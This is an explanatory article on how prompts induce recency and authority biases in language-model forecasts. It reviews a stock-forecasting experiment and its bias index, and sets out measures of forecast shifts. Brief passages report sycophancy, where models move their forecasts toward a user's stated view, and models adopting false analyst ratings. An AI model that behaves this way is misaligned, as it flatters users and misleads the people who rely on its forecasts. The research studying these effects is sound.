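# Recency and authority biases in language-model forecasts: how prompts induce them and how they are measured

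## When a change in a forecast is a bias

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. People now use these models to forecast by asking for the probability of a future event. The model's answer depends on everything in the text they supply, which is called the prompt. A sentence saying that a company's stock fell after its last earnings report can lower the model's probability that the stock will rise after the next one, and so can a sentence saying that Warren Buffett expects a fall.

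Recency bias is the human error of giving the latest outcomes or news more weight in a forecast than they warrant as evidence. Authority bias is the error of giving a claim more weight than its evidence warrants because of who made it. Researchers have begun to test language models for both, but the results are harder to interpret than they seem because the latest outcome and the expert's opinion are often good evidence.

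### What goes into a forecasting prompt

A forecasting prompt needs a question that will have one definite answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) builds each question from a yes-or-no statement and a resolution rule that specifies the source used to settle the outcome. One question, with a forecast date of July 1, 2026, asks whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. An Office for National Statistics release of August 13 settles it. The model gives its probability of a yes as a number between 0 and 1, and may use only what was public before the forecast date. That date must fall after the end of the model's training data, because otherwise the model may remember the answer.

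The rest of the prompt is background. The template in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has slots for a title, a background text and the resolution criteria. It also includes summaries of news articles and explains the scoring rule. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, supplied summaries of 30 news articles per question, published up to 60 days before the question opened. Her prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) and asked for a range before the final probability.

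ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes even more informative details in its prompts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that prompts about a data series state its current value, and that models on one of the two leaderboards also see a prediction market's current forecast. Newer set-ups let the model search for information itself. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 100 tool calls per question in their tests.

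An ordinary forecasting prompt already contains many recent figures and other people's opinions. To test for a bias, an experimenter picks one of these items, called the cue, and compares the forecast from a prompt that includes it with the forecast from a control prompt that omits it or replaces it with a neutral version.

### Scoring a forecast

Nobody can call a forecast of 70% wrong because the event failed to happen once, so scores work over many questions. The usual one is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

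BS = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. In Lu's example, a 90% forecast of rain scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it rains and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it stays dry. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 in both cases.

The Brier score also measures how much a bias worsens a forecast. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. A cue that moves a forecast from a correct 70% to 90% therefore raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25, the same score a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

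A forecaster can get a good (low) score without knowing anything about the individual questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model with a forecast that ignores the content of every question and gives only the base rate, the share of such questions that resolve yes. If that share is 10%, always answering 10% scores 0.09, which looks excellent.

Calibration is a separate matter. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. If a model gives 80% on 50 questions and only 30 of the events happen, the real rate is 60% and the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Wang and colleagues sort forecasts into ten equal-width bins, take the gap between the mean forecast and the share of yes outcomes in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be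 useless, like the one in the example above who always answers 10%.

By such measures, the best systems of 2026 forecast about as well as skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems that are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline dates from 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant margin in Metaculus's summer 2026 forecasting contest. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes start-ups that sell such forecasts to hedge funds and governments, and developers who bet on prediction markets with their own systems.

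### The terms and where they come from

Each line in the right-hand column could produce one of the effects when placed beside a question such as "Will this company's stock rise in the week after its earnings report? Give a probability."

| Term | Meaning | Line in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recency bias | Giving the latest outcomes or news more weight than their evidential value warrants | "After the previous report, the stock fell." |
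| Position effect | A change in the answer that comes from where an item stands in the prompt, whatever its date | "Orders rose in May. Margins shrank in May." (then the same two sentences in reverse order) |
| Authority bias | Giving a claim more weight than its evidence warrants because of its supposed author | "Warren Buffett expects the stock to fall." |
| Anchoring | A shift of a numerical estimate towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one | "A random draw gave the number 12. Is the probability above or below 12%?" |
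| Sycophancy | A model's excessive accommodation of its user's views or preferences | "I'm certain it will fall, and I've sold all my shares." |

Two literatures use the word "recency" differently. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) use it to mean a preference for whatever a reader encountered last. *Behavioral Bias of Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Lin and Chiu, 2024), which describes a stock-forecasting experiment with built-in recency and authority cues, uses the finance meaning, a tendency to overestimate how likely recent events are to recur, and notes the difference. In a table of quarterly results with the newest at the top, the two meanings refer to different rows, because the model reads the latest result first and the oldest last. "Position effect" is the better name for anything that depends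 on order alone.

Anchoring has the clearest experimental origin. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described people who watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. The difference is easy to interpret as a bias because the wheel carried no information about the United Nations.

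The human research behind recency bias is less clear-cut, because past returns might help predict future ones. Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer, in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), compared six sources of data on investors' expectations of the stock market between 1963 and 2011. Investors had high expectations when past returns had been high, which was when standard valuation models implied low future returns. Economists call this overextrapolation, which means projecting recent values of a series further forward than the process behind it justifies.

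On authority bias, Xiao et al. and Alessa et al. both cite Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the highest setting. The experiment is only loosely related to forecasting, because the volunteers were asked to follow an order, not to believe a prediction. Sycophancy has no comparable classic experiment; chatbot researchers took the word from everyday speech.

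A single sentence can also cause several effects at once. "Warren Buffett puts the chance at 20%" contains a famous name and a number, and its position may matter too if it comes at the end of the prompt. If adding it lowers the forecast, the drop could come from authority bias, anchoring or a position effect, or it could be reasonable.

### Influence and evidential value

The last possibility is the difficult one. When ForecastBench prompts included the market's forecast, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, nearly copied it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact market figure. That is close to the maximum influence a cue can have, but copying was also a good policy because prediction markets are accurate. In August 2026 the pseudonymous forum author Dominus (2026) counted 442 ForecastBench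 entrants that had scored worse than the market price they were given, and none that had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. The copied prices were typically ten days old, so a model with search could have done better by looking up the current price, but ignoring the price in the prompt would have been worse than copying it.

A cue's influence is the difference between the forecast with the cue and the forecast from the control prompt. The warranted update is how much the information in the cue should change the forecast. Bias is the difference between the influence and the warranted update, so an experiment that reports only the influence has not shown a bias unless its design determines the warranted update.

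With an expert of known accuracy, the warranted update follows from counting. Suppose that in 100 past cases of some kind the outcome was "up" 80 times and "down" 20 times, so that the forecast without any expert is 80% for "up". An expert now says "down". Let a be the expert's accuracy in both directions, meaning that the expert calls a share a of the "up" cases "up" and the same share of the "down" cases "down". The warranted probability of "up" is then the share of "up" cases among all those in which the expert says "down":

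P(up | expert says "down") = 0.8(1 − a) / [0.8(1 − a) + 0.2a]

| Expert's accuracy | "Up" cases called "down" (of 80) | "Down" cases called "down" (of 20) | Warranted probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 60% | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| 80% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 90% | 8 | 18 | 31% |

A model might answer 80% on the control prompt and 60% once the prompt quotes the expert. If the expert does no better than chance, the whole 20-point shift is bias. If the expert is right 60% of the time, about 7 points of the shift are justified and the other 13 are bias. If the expert is right 80% of the time, the model should have gone down to 50%, so it moved too little.

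The expert's accuracy has to hold in both directions. An overall hit rate is not enough, because a pundit who says "up" every time is right in 80 of the 100 cases but adds no information. Prompts that quote a celebrated investor usually give no hit rate, and a long record of buying good companies does not necessarily make someone accurate about what one stock will do next week. The model therefore has to guess the expert's accuracy, and so does a researcher who wants to call the model's answer biased.

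Whether a recent outcome should change a forecast depends on whether the forecast already accounts for it. Suppose the latest of the 100 cases was a "down". If the cases are independent and alike, their order carries no information, and the 80% already includes that "down", so mentioning it again in the prompt is no reason to change the forecast. A new "down" after those 100 cases changes the record to 80 "up" out of 101, or 79%. With only ten earlier cases, eight of them "up", a new "down" would lower the estimate from 80% to 73%, so a single new outcome can matter when the record is short.

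If outcomes persist, the last result should affect the forecast. Suppose "up" follows "up" 87.5% of the time and follows "down" 50% of the time. Over the long run 80% of outcomes are "up", but right after a "down" the correct forecast is 50%. A model that dropped its forecast from 80% to 50% when told the last outcome was "down" would be correct here, although the same change would be a large bias if outcomes were independent. Whether earnings reactions or inflation figures are closer to persistent or independent has to be tested separately for each series.

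The eventual outcome also does not settle whether an update was warranted. Good Judgment reports that after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets moved sharply towards pricing in an end to the Federal Reserve's tightening, while its own forecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. The company presents this as an overreaction by the market, which it may have been, but one event picked afterwards by an interested party cannot show that the market's odds were wrong given what people knew that week. A bank failure is a real reason to expect a more cautious central bank.

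Changing a forecast too little is also an error. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast the same events on a series of dates, with access to the news up to each date. The mean Brier score fell from 0.670 over the first third of an event's dates to 0.606 over the final third. (Most of the events had more than two possible outcomes, so these scores are not comparable with the yes-or-no figures above.) Models without research tools showed no such improvement. The gains were largest where the models recorded the most new evidence, so recent news was worth following there. Wang and colleagues traced their agents' mistakes through the research logs and found some cases where the agents favored unofficial reports over newer official statements. In those cases the agents gave too little weight to both recency and authority, and a model trained to discount both would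 presumably make this mistake more often.

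## A stock-forecasting experiment that induces both biases

At a 2024 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, Xiao and colleagues presented a test of both biases that asked language models whether a company's share price would rise after its latest earnings report. They picked cases in which the past record pointed one way, then added a contrary cue, either the most recent comparable outcome or a famous investor's prediction. They concluded that both cues strongly influenced five open models, which anyone can download and run, and hardly influenced GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

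The scores come from 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to current ones. The design is still worth examining in detail because the paper prints both prompts in full and its measure of bias is easy to misread.

### The task and the data

Listed American companies report their profits every quarter, usually as earnings per share (EPS), which is profit divided by the number of shares. Analysts publish estimates beforehand, and investors call the difference between the reported and estimated figures the surprise. On January 25, 2016, for example, the oil-services company Halliburton reported EPS of $0.31 against an estimate of $0.24, a positive surprise of 29%.

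The model had to give the probability that the "weekly average stock price" would go up after such a report, though the prompt does not specify which week's average is the starting point. Xiao and colleagues then scored only the direction of each forecast, "up" or "down", presumably by checking whether the probability was above 0.5.

All six models could read both images and text, so Xiao and colleagues showed them a year of daily prices as a chart. Written out as text, the prices would take more than 20,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads, and many models of this kind could take in only about 4,000. Green triangles on the chart marked the dates of reports with a positive surprise, and red triangles marked those with a negative surprise. A model that reads charts badly will make mistakes on this task that are unrelated to recency or authority. The researchers suspect this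 happened with MobileVLM, a lightweight model that cannot handle high-resolution images.

Xiao and colleagues call their data set DynoStock. It holds daily prices and quarterly EPS reports for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from January 2000 to April 11, 2024. The name reflects how the code downloads the data afresh, so that anyone can add later quarters. They did not limit the test to reports published after the models were trained, so some models may have seen the outcomes before. The models' low accuracy suggests that memory did not help much.

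### Histories that contradict the cue

The paper's term for the direction in which a cue points is "bias signal." For recency, this is the direction the share price moved after the most recent earlier report with the same kind of surprise, positive or negative, as the new one. For authority, it is the direction a well-known investor or bank supposedly predicts.

The "bias context" is a stretch of history in which more than 80% of the comparable cases went against the signal. For example, if the famous investor predicts a fall, the share must have risen after more than 80% of the comparable reports. The authority version also requires that more than 80% of the earlier reports had the same kind of surprise as the latest. The recency version lacks this condition, so even a long window may contain only a few comparable reports.

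Xiao and colleagues used windows of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 quarterly reports, or roughly one to five years. Each window begins 30 days before its first report and ends on the day of its last, so the chart includes no later prices.

The amount of evidence behind "over 80%" varies widely. In the authority test, a four-report window has only three earlier reports, and all three must have gone the same way to pass the threshold. If prices moved like coin tosses after earnings reports, that would happen a quarter of the time. In the recency test, a four-report window cannot meet the rule as written, because the last comparable case agrees with the signal by definition and at most two of the three earlier cases (67%) can go against it. Presumably the count left out the last case, so "over 80%" would rest on at most two reports in such a window. With the last case included, the share can exceed 80%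 only if there are at least six comparable reports.

### The two prompts

Both prompts begin by giving the model the role of an expert in behavioral finance who is "familiar with cognitive biases", and ask it to think step by step like a superforecaster. This opening is already a mild warning against bias. A background passage explains that positive surprises typically raise the share price and negative ones lower it.

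Both also contain a strange rule that the question resolves yes "if and ONLY if you make a prediction" between 0 and 1. Taken literally, this means that the model makes the answer yes by answering, so the correct forecast is always 1. The sample answers show no sign that any model read the rule that way, but it does show how rough the instructions were.

The sample recency prompt concerns a report of January 27, 2021. It lists two facts: the share price fell after more than 80% of comparable reports, and it rose after the most recent one. The second fact is followed directly by a note that the latest movement "may affect market sentiment and influence the stock price".

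The sample authority prompt concerns Halliburton's January 2016 report. The company's share price had risen after more than 80% of comparable reports. The prompt then describes Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, as a "respected economic thought leader" whose predictions can sway global markets, and quotes him as expecting the price to fall.

| Part of the prompt | Recency version | Authority version |
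|---|---|---|
| Past record | Over 80% of comparable cases went one way | Over 80% of comparable cases went one way |
| Comment on the record | None | Past statistics are important because the pattern will probably continue |
| Cue | The last comparable case went the other way | A well-known figure predicts the other direction |
| Comment on the cue | It may affect sentiment and the price | The figure has a high reputation and moves markets |
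| Company | Not named | Named |
| Closing advice | Use only the information provided | The same, plus a request to consider all of it and not focus on one aspect |

A model's recency score and its authority score are therefore not comparable. The recency prompt gives a reason to follow the cue but none to follow the record, while the authority prompt gives reasons for both and is more explicit about the reason to follow the record. If a model is swayed less by Dalio than by the latest outcome, it may be following the advice in the note about statistics.

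The larger omission is that Xiao and colleagues never scored the models on a control prompt with the same cases but no cue, so their results don't show what the models would have answered without the mention of Dalio or the last report.

One of the paper's illustrations shows how an answer can match a cue without being caused by it. To demonstrate the value of their detailed prompt, the researchers also gave Mini-Gemini, one of the open models, a short prompt for the January 2021 case. The short prompt included the chart and the latest EPS figures but not the 80% statement or the recency cue. Mini-Gemini wrote that there was "a high probability" of a rise, citing the positive surprise, and gave no number. With the full prompt it answered 0.65. That answer agrees with the cue, but the model also leaned towards a rise without the cue, and its reasoning on the full prompt again included the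 positive surprise. The short prompt is not a proper control, because it also lacks the 80% statement, and a single case proves little.

### The Behavioral Bias Index and the scores

To measure bias, Xiao and colleagues defined a Behavioral Bias Index (BBI):

BBI = (wrong predictions that match the bias signal) / (all wrong predictions)

If a model makes 40 mistakes and 10 of them go in the direction of the cue, its BBI is 25%.

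The researchers tested all six models on the same 500 cases per bias, 100 for each of the five window lengths. The table gives the averages over the five lengths.

| Model | Accuracy, recency | BBI, recency | Accuracy, authority | BBI, authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.4% | 1.9% | 58.2% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral 7B | 57.0% | 6.4% | 55.6% | 14.5% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | 56.0% | 12.5% | 50.8% | 55.6% |
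| Phi-3-vision-128k | 57.6% | 18.7% | 48.2% | 23.5% |
| MobileVLM V2 7B | 51.2% | 27.3% | 51.0% | 39.6% |
| Mini-Gemini 7B HD | 54.8% | 30.2% | 56.0% | 14.6% |

GPT-4o got about 208 of its 500 recency cases wrong, but only about four of those wrong answers matched the latest outcome. In the authority test, it made 209 mistakes, of which about three agreed with the expert. MiniCPM made about 246 mistakes in the authority test, and about 137 of them agreed with the expert.

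The models differ much less in accuracy than in the index. In the recency test, GPT-4o got four more cases right out of 500 than Phi-3-vision, although its BBI was a tenth as high. No model did much better than a coin flip. On their conference poster, Xiao and colleagues describe GPT-4o as "almost uninfluenced, even surpassing human", but they did not test any people.

### What the index measures

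A simple model of the experiment, which is not in the paper, shows what a given BBI means. Let q be the probability that the actual outcome goes against the cue, and let r be the probability that the model's prediction follows the cue. Assume for now that the model is no more likely to follow the cue when the cue happens to be right. There are two ways for the model to be wrong:

- It follows the cue and the outcome goes against the cue, with probability rq. The BBI counts this mistake as biased.
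- It goes against the cue and the outcome agrees with the cue, with probability (1 − r)(1 − q). The BBI does not count this one as biased.

The index is therefore

BBI = rq / [rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)]

A model that guesses by coin toss has r = 0.5, which reduces the formula to BBI = q, so a model without bias does not score zero. If 58% of outcomes go against Ray Dalio's view, for example, 58% of the model's mistakes will agree with him, even though its guesses don't depend on his view.

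The share of outcomes that went against the cue, q, was probably about 58%. GPT-4o almost always predicted against the cue, so its accuracy, 58% in both tests, is close to q. With q at 0.58, the published scores imply that each model followed the cue in the following shares of cases.

| Model | Followed the latest outcome | Followed the expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 5% | 11% |
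| MiniCPM | 9% | 48% |
| Phi-3-vision | 14% | 18% |
| MobileVLM | 21% | 32% |
| Mini-Gemini | 24% | 11% |

These are rough estimates. All the models saw the same cases, so if the assumption of independence were exact, every row of the results would imply the same q. Instead, solving for q from each model's accuracy and BBI gives values between 46% and 60%.

The highest BBI in the study, MiniCPM's 55.6% with experts, is slightly below what random guessing would produce, and its accuracy of 50.8% is also close to chance. All the open models' forecasts agreed with the historical record more often than with the cue, most by a wide margin. Xiao and colleagues are right that the models differ a lot, but their claim that the open ones "suffer significantly" from both biases needs a control prompt to support it.

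The cues may still have had an effect. MiniCPM followed the cue in about 9% of the recency cases and about 48% of the authority cases, even though the authority prompt includes an explicit request to use past statistics. The quoted expert is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the two prompts differ in so many other ways that the size of the expert's effect is unknown.

GPT-4o could also have scored low by simply following one line of the prompt. A model can get a BBI of zero without any understanding of bias if it always predicts what happened in "over 80%" of past cases.

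Patterns that had held in more than 80% of the earlier cases held only about 58% of the time in the case to be forecast. One likely reason is that the researchers searched for windows with lopsided records, and part of any lopsided record is luck, which does not carry over to the next report. A forecaster who took the figure at face value and always gave the historical direction an 80% probability would count as unbiased on the index, but would have an expected Brier score of 0.58 × 0.42 + (0.80 − 0.58)² = 0.292, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

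The index's definition creates two further weaknesses. Because the index covers only mistakes, a model that is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and follows the cue in all five has a BBI of 100%, while one that makes 40 mistakes and follows the cue in 10 of them has a BBI of 25%. The first model followed a misleading cue half as often as the second, but its score is four times as high. The index also records only the direction of an answer, so a model that lowers its probability of a rise from 80% to 55% after reading the expert's remark still counts as having predicted "up". Other measures avoid both problems by comparing forecasts made with and without the cue.

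### Longer histories

Xiao and colleagues report that recency bias, as measured by the BBI, generally fell in the open models as the window grew to include more reports. LLaVA-NeXT's BBI fell to GPT-4o's level once the window was longer than 12 reports, while GPT-4o's stayed below 5% at every length. Accuracy did not improve as the BBI fell. In the authority test, the researchers found no clear relationship between window length and either measure.

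More history plausibly helps. But a good forecaster would also give the latest outcome more weight when the record is short, so part of the higher BBI in short windows could be a reasonable response to limited evidence.

The comparison also varies more than window length, because each length had its own sample of 100 cases. The share of outcomes that went against the cue, q, may have differed between samples, and that alone can change the BBI. A model that follows the cue in 20% of cases has a BBI of 32% if q is 65%, and of 20% if q is 50%. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences between the samples explain why accuracy went up and down with window length, and the same differences would affect the BBI. With about 40 to 50 mistakes per sample, a single answer shifts the score by two percentage points or more. A cleaner test would keep the companies and dates fixed and vary only how much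 of the history the models see.

### Ray Dalio and Halliburton

The appendix includes all six models' answers to the Halliburton question. Halliburton's share price had risen after more than 80% of comparable reports, but Dalio supposedly expected it to fall, and it in fact rose.

Because the prompt states the record, we can calculate how accurate Dalio would have to be to justify these answers. Suppose the probability of a rise was 80% before his remark, which is odds of 4 to 1. If Dalio is right with probability a in both directions (the same assumption as for the expert of known accuracy), his prediction of a fall multiplies those odds by (1 − a)/a. MiniCPM answered 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4. That is a 16-fold drop, so Dalio would have to be right about 94% of the time (a = 16/17).

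| Model | Probability of a rise | Accuracy this implies for Dalio |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-vision | 0.75 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 63% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.67 | 66% |
| Mini-Gemini | 0.67 | 66% |
| MiniCPM | 0.20 | 94% |
| MobileVLM | 0.1667 | 95% |

If the two low answers really are responses to Dalio's remark, they are overreactions, because nobody predicts the direction of individual shares after earnings reports with 94% accuracy. The other four answers are consistent with treating him as somewhat better than chance, which may overrate him but is not unreasonable.

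The written reasoning makes the two low answers harder to interpret. MiniCPM mentioned the record and the remark, wrote that it had to weigh them, and then gave 0.2 without doing so. MobileVLM wrote that Dalio expected "a negative surprise in the latest EPS report", although the prompt already contained that report and its surprise was positive. Its answer seems to come at least partly from misreading the prompt. Phi-3-vision did not mention Dalio, so his remark may not have affected its answer of 0.75.

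The BBI misses any influence that Dalio's view had on GPT-4o's answer. The model wrote that the historical data "cannot be ignored" and that Dalio's contrary view tempered the likelihood of a rise. If it would otherwise have answered 0.8, his remark lowered the forecast by 10 percentage points. The answer is still scored as a correct call of "up" and does not enter the BBI.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that some models gave low answers because they had acquired a strong belief in authority figures from their training data. The experiment cannot test this. A first step would be to replace Dalio with an invented investor of the same description, since the training data would contain nothing about that person.

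The forecasts may also change because the prompt describes the expert's effect on the market. Dalio is one of eleven people and institutions on the researchers' list, and every entry includes a sentence about market impact. Warren Buffett's entry, for example, explains that a positive comment from him can send a share price up sharply. If a remark can move the price by itself, it is a reason to change the forecast even if the expert is a poor judge of companies.

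That is partly true, at least for Buffett. *The Buffett Effect* (Smolinski and Saridevi, 2026) compared 24 well-known fund managers with 24 similar but obscure ones, using the quarterly filings in which large American investors disclose their holdings. It measured how much more a share gained when a fund disclosed a new position than when it disclosed a complete sale. This gap was wider for the well-known managers, by 0.25 percentage points over the filing day and the next trading day, and by 0.42 points over the filing day and the next five. The effect was concentrated among the most famous managers, and the gains did not reverse within a month.

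That effect is small. If share prices typically move by about 6% in the week after an earnings report (a standard deviation assumed for illustration), an extra 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points would raise the chance of a gain from 50% to about 53%. A filing also reveals a purchase with real money, which is better evidence than a one-line remark. Dalio lacks even this much support, because Smolinski and Saridevi excluded Bridgewater, along with Kenneth Griffin's Citadel and Larry Fink's BlackRock, on the grounds that such firms' filings carry little information about individual shares. All three men are on the list that Xiao and colleagues used. The evidence could justify a change of a few points for Buffett, but not one nearly as large as the drop from 80% to 20%.

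### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models, although the code is public. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 but kept it available to developers. Researchers could therefore still repeat the experiment after that date on both GPT-4o and current models, and add the missing control prompt.

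Most later research on language models and finance addresses different questions. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) shows GPT, Claude and Gemini models charts of past prices and asks how much they would invest, while *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) studies forecasts based on past returns. Methods also vary, and *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) finds no standard framework for assessing biases in financial uses of these models.

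The closest successor for authority bias is Hu and Zhao's *Fin-Bias* (2026), which tests how stock analysts' opinions affect models' ratings. They collected 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies, each about 4,000 tokens long, with the analyst's rating (bullish, neutral or bearish) in the first sentence. They asked each model for its own rating under three conditions: with the report intact, with the first sentence removed, and with the real rating replaced by a false one. The version without the first sentence is the control that Xiao and colleagues lacked.

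OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the analyst in 87.4% of cases when it read the report with the rating removed, and in 94.6% when the rating was included. For Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 79.5% and 90.6%. The explicit rating added only about seven points to GPT-5's agreement, but a study without the rating-removed control would have put its "herding" at almost 95%.

The false ratings are a stronger test because they contradict the report that follows. GPT-5 adopted them in about 34% of cases, Claude 4 Sonnet in about 36%, and the open models in 11% to 60%. Without any rating, GPT-5 agreed with the real one in 87% of cases, so it could have matched the false one in at most 13%. The false sentence therefore changed its answer in roughly a fifth of cases or more. An unsupported opinion influenced a strong model released after GPT-4o, at least when the opinion appeared at the very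 top of a long document.

Hu and Zhao did not use famous names, so their result concerns the influence of professional opinion, not celebrity. The position of the rating may also have contributed. Following the real analysts did not hurt the models' forecasts much, because those forecasts were not very accurate to begin with. Measured against later share returns, the analysts' ratings were right about 33% of the time, and so were GPT-5's, with or without the analyst's sentence. A model that always answered "neutral" would have been more accurate than all of them, since 40% of the cases came out as neutral.

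## How the size of a shift is measured

The control prompt that Xiao and colleagues lacked is easy to add, but the difference between forecasts with and without the cue is harder to interpret, because a language model rarely gives the same number twice and part of any change may be justified. Most of the designs described here come from work on factual questions and numerical estimates, but they need little change to be used with forecasts.

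### Building the test

The simplest control leaves out the cue. In the anchoring test from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the model estimates a quantity directly in the control version, but first compares it with a given number in the other. When the cue is somebody's opinion, the difference measured this way also includes the effect of hearing that anyone has a view at all. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) held that effect constant in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, which used factual questions. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then told them that another language model, with a stated accuracy, had also answered. The neutral version showed "xx" in place of that model's answer.

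The cue should also appear in both directions. Suppose a prediction of a fall lowers a forecast by 10 points. That looks like influence until an identical prediction of a rise lowers it by 8 points as well. The model would then be reacting mostly to the extra sentence and hardly at all to its content. The adviser in Kumaran and colleagues' study agreed with the model's first answer in one version and contradicted it in another. For recency, the equivalent is to flip the last outcome and leave the earlier ones alone, though this also changes the overall record by one case. (Economists often regress forecasts on past returns instead.)

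A test of authority bias must present the same claim with an authoritative source and with a neutral one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment that attributes identical numbers once to a random-number generator and once to a "reliable reference source". *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compares answers attributed to friends, human experts and other language models.

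*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) shows why this control matters. Models were asked for probabilities with no opinion in the prompt, with a prediction from someone with a common first name, and with the same prediction from "I", the user. The user's prediction moved GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, by about 0.40 on the log-odds scale explained below, roughly a step from 50% to 60%. The stranger's prediction moved it by 0.32, so only 0.08 of the shift came from the opinion being the user's. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, the stranger's prediction moved the forecast slightly in the opposite direction, so the whole shift came from the opinion being the user's. If the two sources differ in expertise, the prompt should also state the same track record for both to keep the evidence equal.

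Repeated sampling separates the shift from random variation. If a model's answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of 14, so an apparent 15-point effect could easily be noise. With 100 answers to each prompt, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.4 points. More samples only make the estimate for one question more precise, so researchers also need many different questions to show that a cue moves forecasts in general.

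The size of a shift can also depend on how much detail the prompt gives, which a study using only one level of detail would miss. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 220 scenarios of everyday judgment, such as estimating a quantity or choosing between two options. Each scenario had 25 versions with different specifics, and each version appeared at five levels of prompt detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts per model. More detail reduced availability bias, the habit of judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind, by up to 14.9%. It increased another bias, blaming people's character for what their circumstances caused, by up to 8.8%.

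Some wording changes also change the evidence. In a small extra test, Atwell and colleagues changed the user's "I think" to "I'm pretty sure", and the shift in Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.48 to 1.11. Part of that increase may be reasonable, because people who are sure are right more often than people who are guessing. The order of items also needs to vary, so the experiments in *Human aversion?* (2025) swap the positions of two advisers.

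### The same answers under six measures

Take again a kind of share that rises after 80% of earnings reports. An adviser is right 60% of the time in both directions. She always gives a 20% chance of a rise when she expects a fall, and 95% when she expects a rise. Two invented models give these average forecasts over many samples:

| Model | Control prompt | Adviser says 20% | Adviser says 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
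| A | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 70% | 94% |

The paired shift is the forecast with the cue minus the forecast from the control prompt, averaged across questions. When the adviser says 20%, the paired shift is −20 points for both models. This measure is the easiest to read, but it counts a move from 50% to 52% the same as one from 97% to 99%, even though the second cuts the chance of the opposite outcome by two thirds, from 3% to 1%.

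The log-odds shift corrects for this. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the shift is the change in their natural logarithm:

Log-odds shift = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Here p₀ is the control forecast and p₁ is the forecast with the cue. The advantage of this scale is that evidence of a given strength should produce the same shift from any starting point. If an adviser who is right 60% of the time predicts a fall, the forecast should move by ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. Model A's forecast moved by −0.98 and model B's by −1.35, so both moved too far. The measure is oversensitive at the extremes, where a change from 99% to 99.9% counts as a larger shift than a change from 30% to 80%. Answers of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the researcher must cap them or leave them out.

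Weight of advice comes from research on how people use other people's estimates:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked people to predict New York apartment prices before and after seeing a computer model's prediction. It measured the shift as the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A weight of 1 means the person adopted the advice, and 0.5 means they averaged it with their own estimate. The measure distinguishes someone who moved a long way towards the advice from someone who was already close to it. The paper's version takes absolute values, so a move away from the advice looks like a move towards it.

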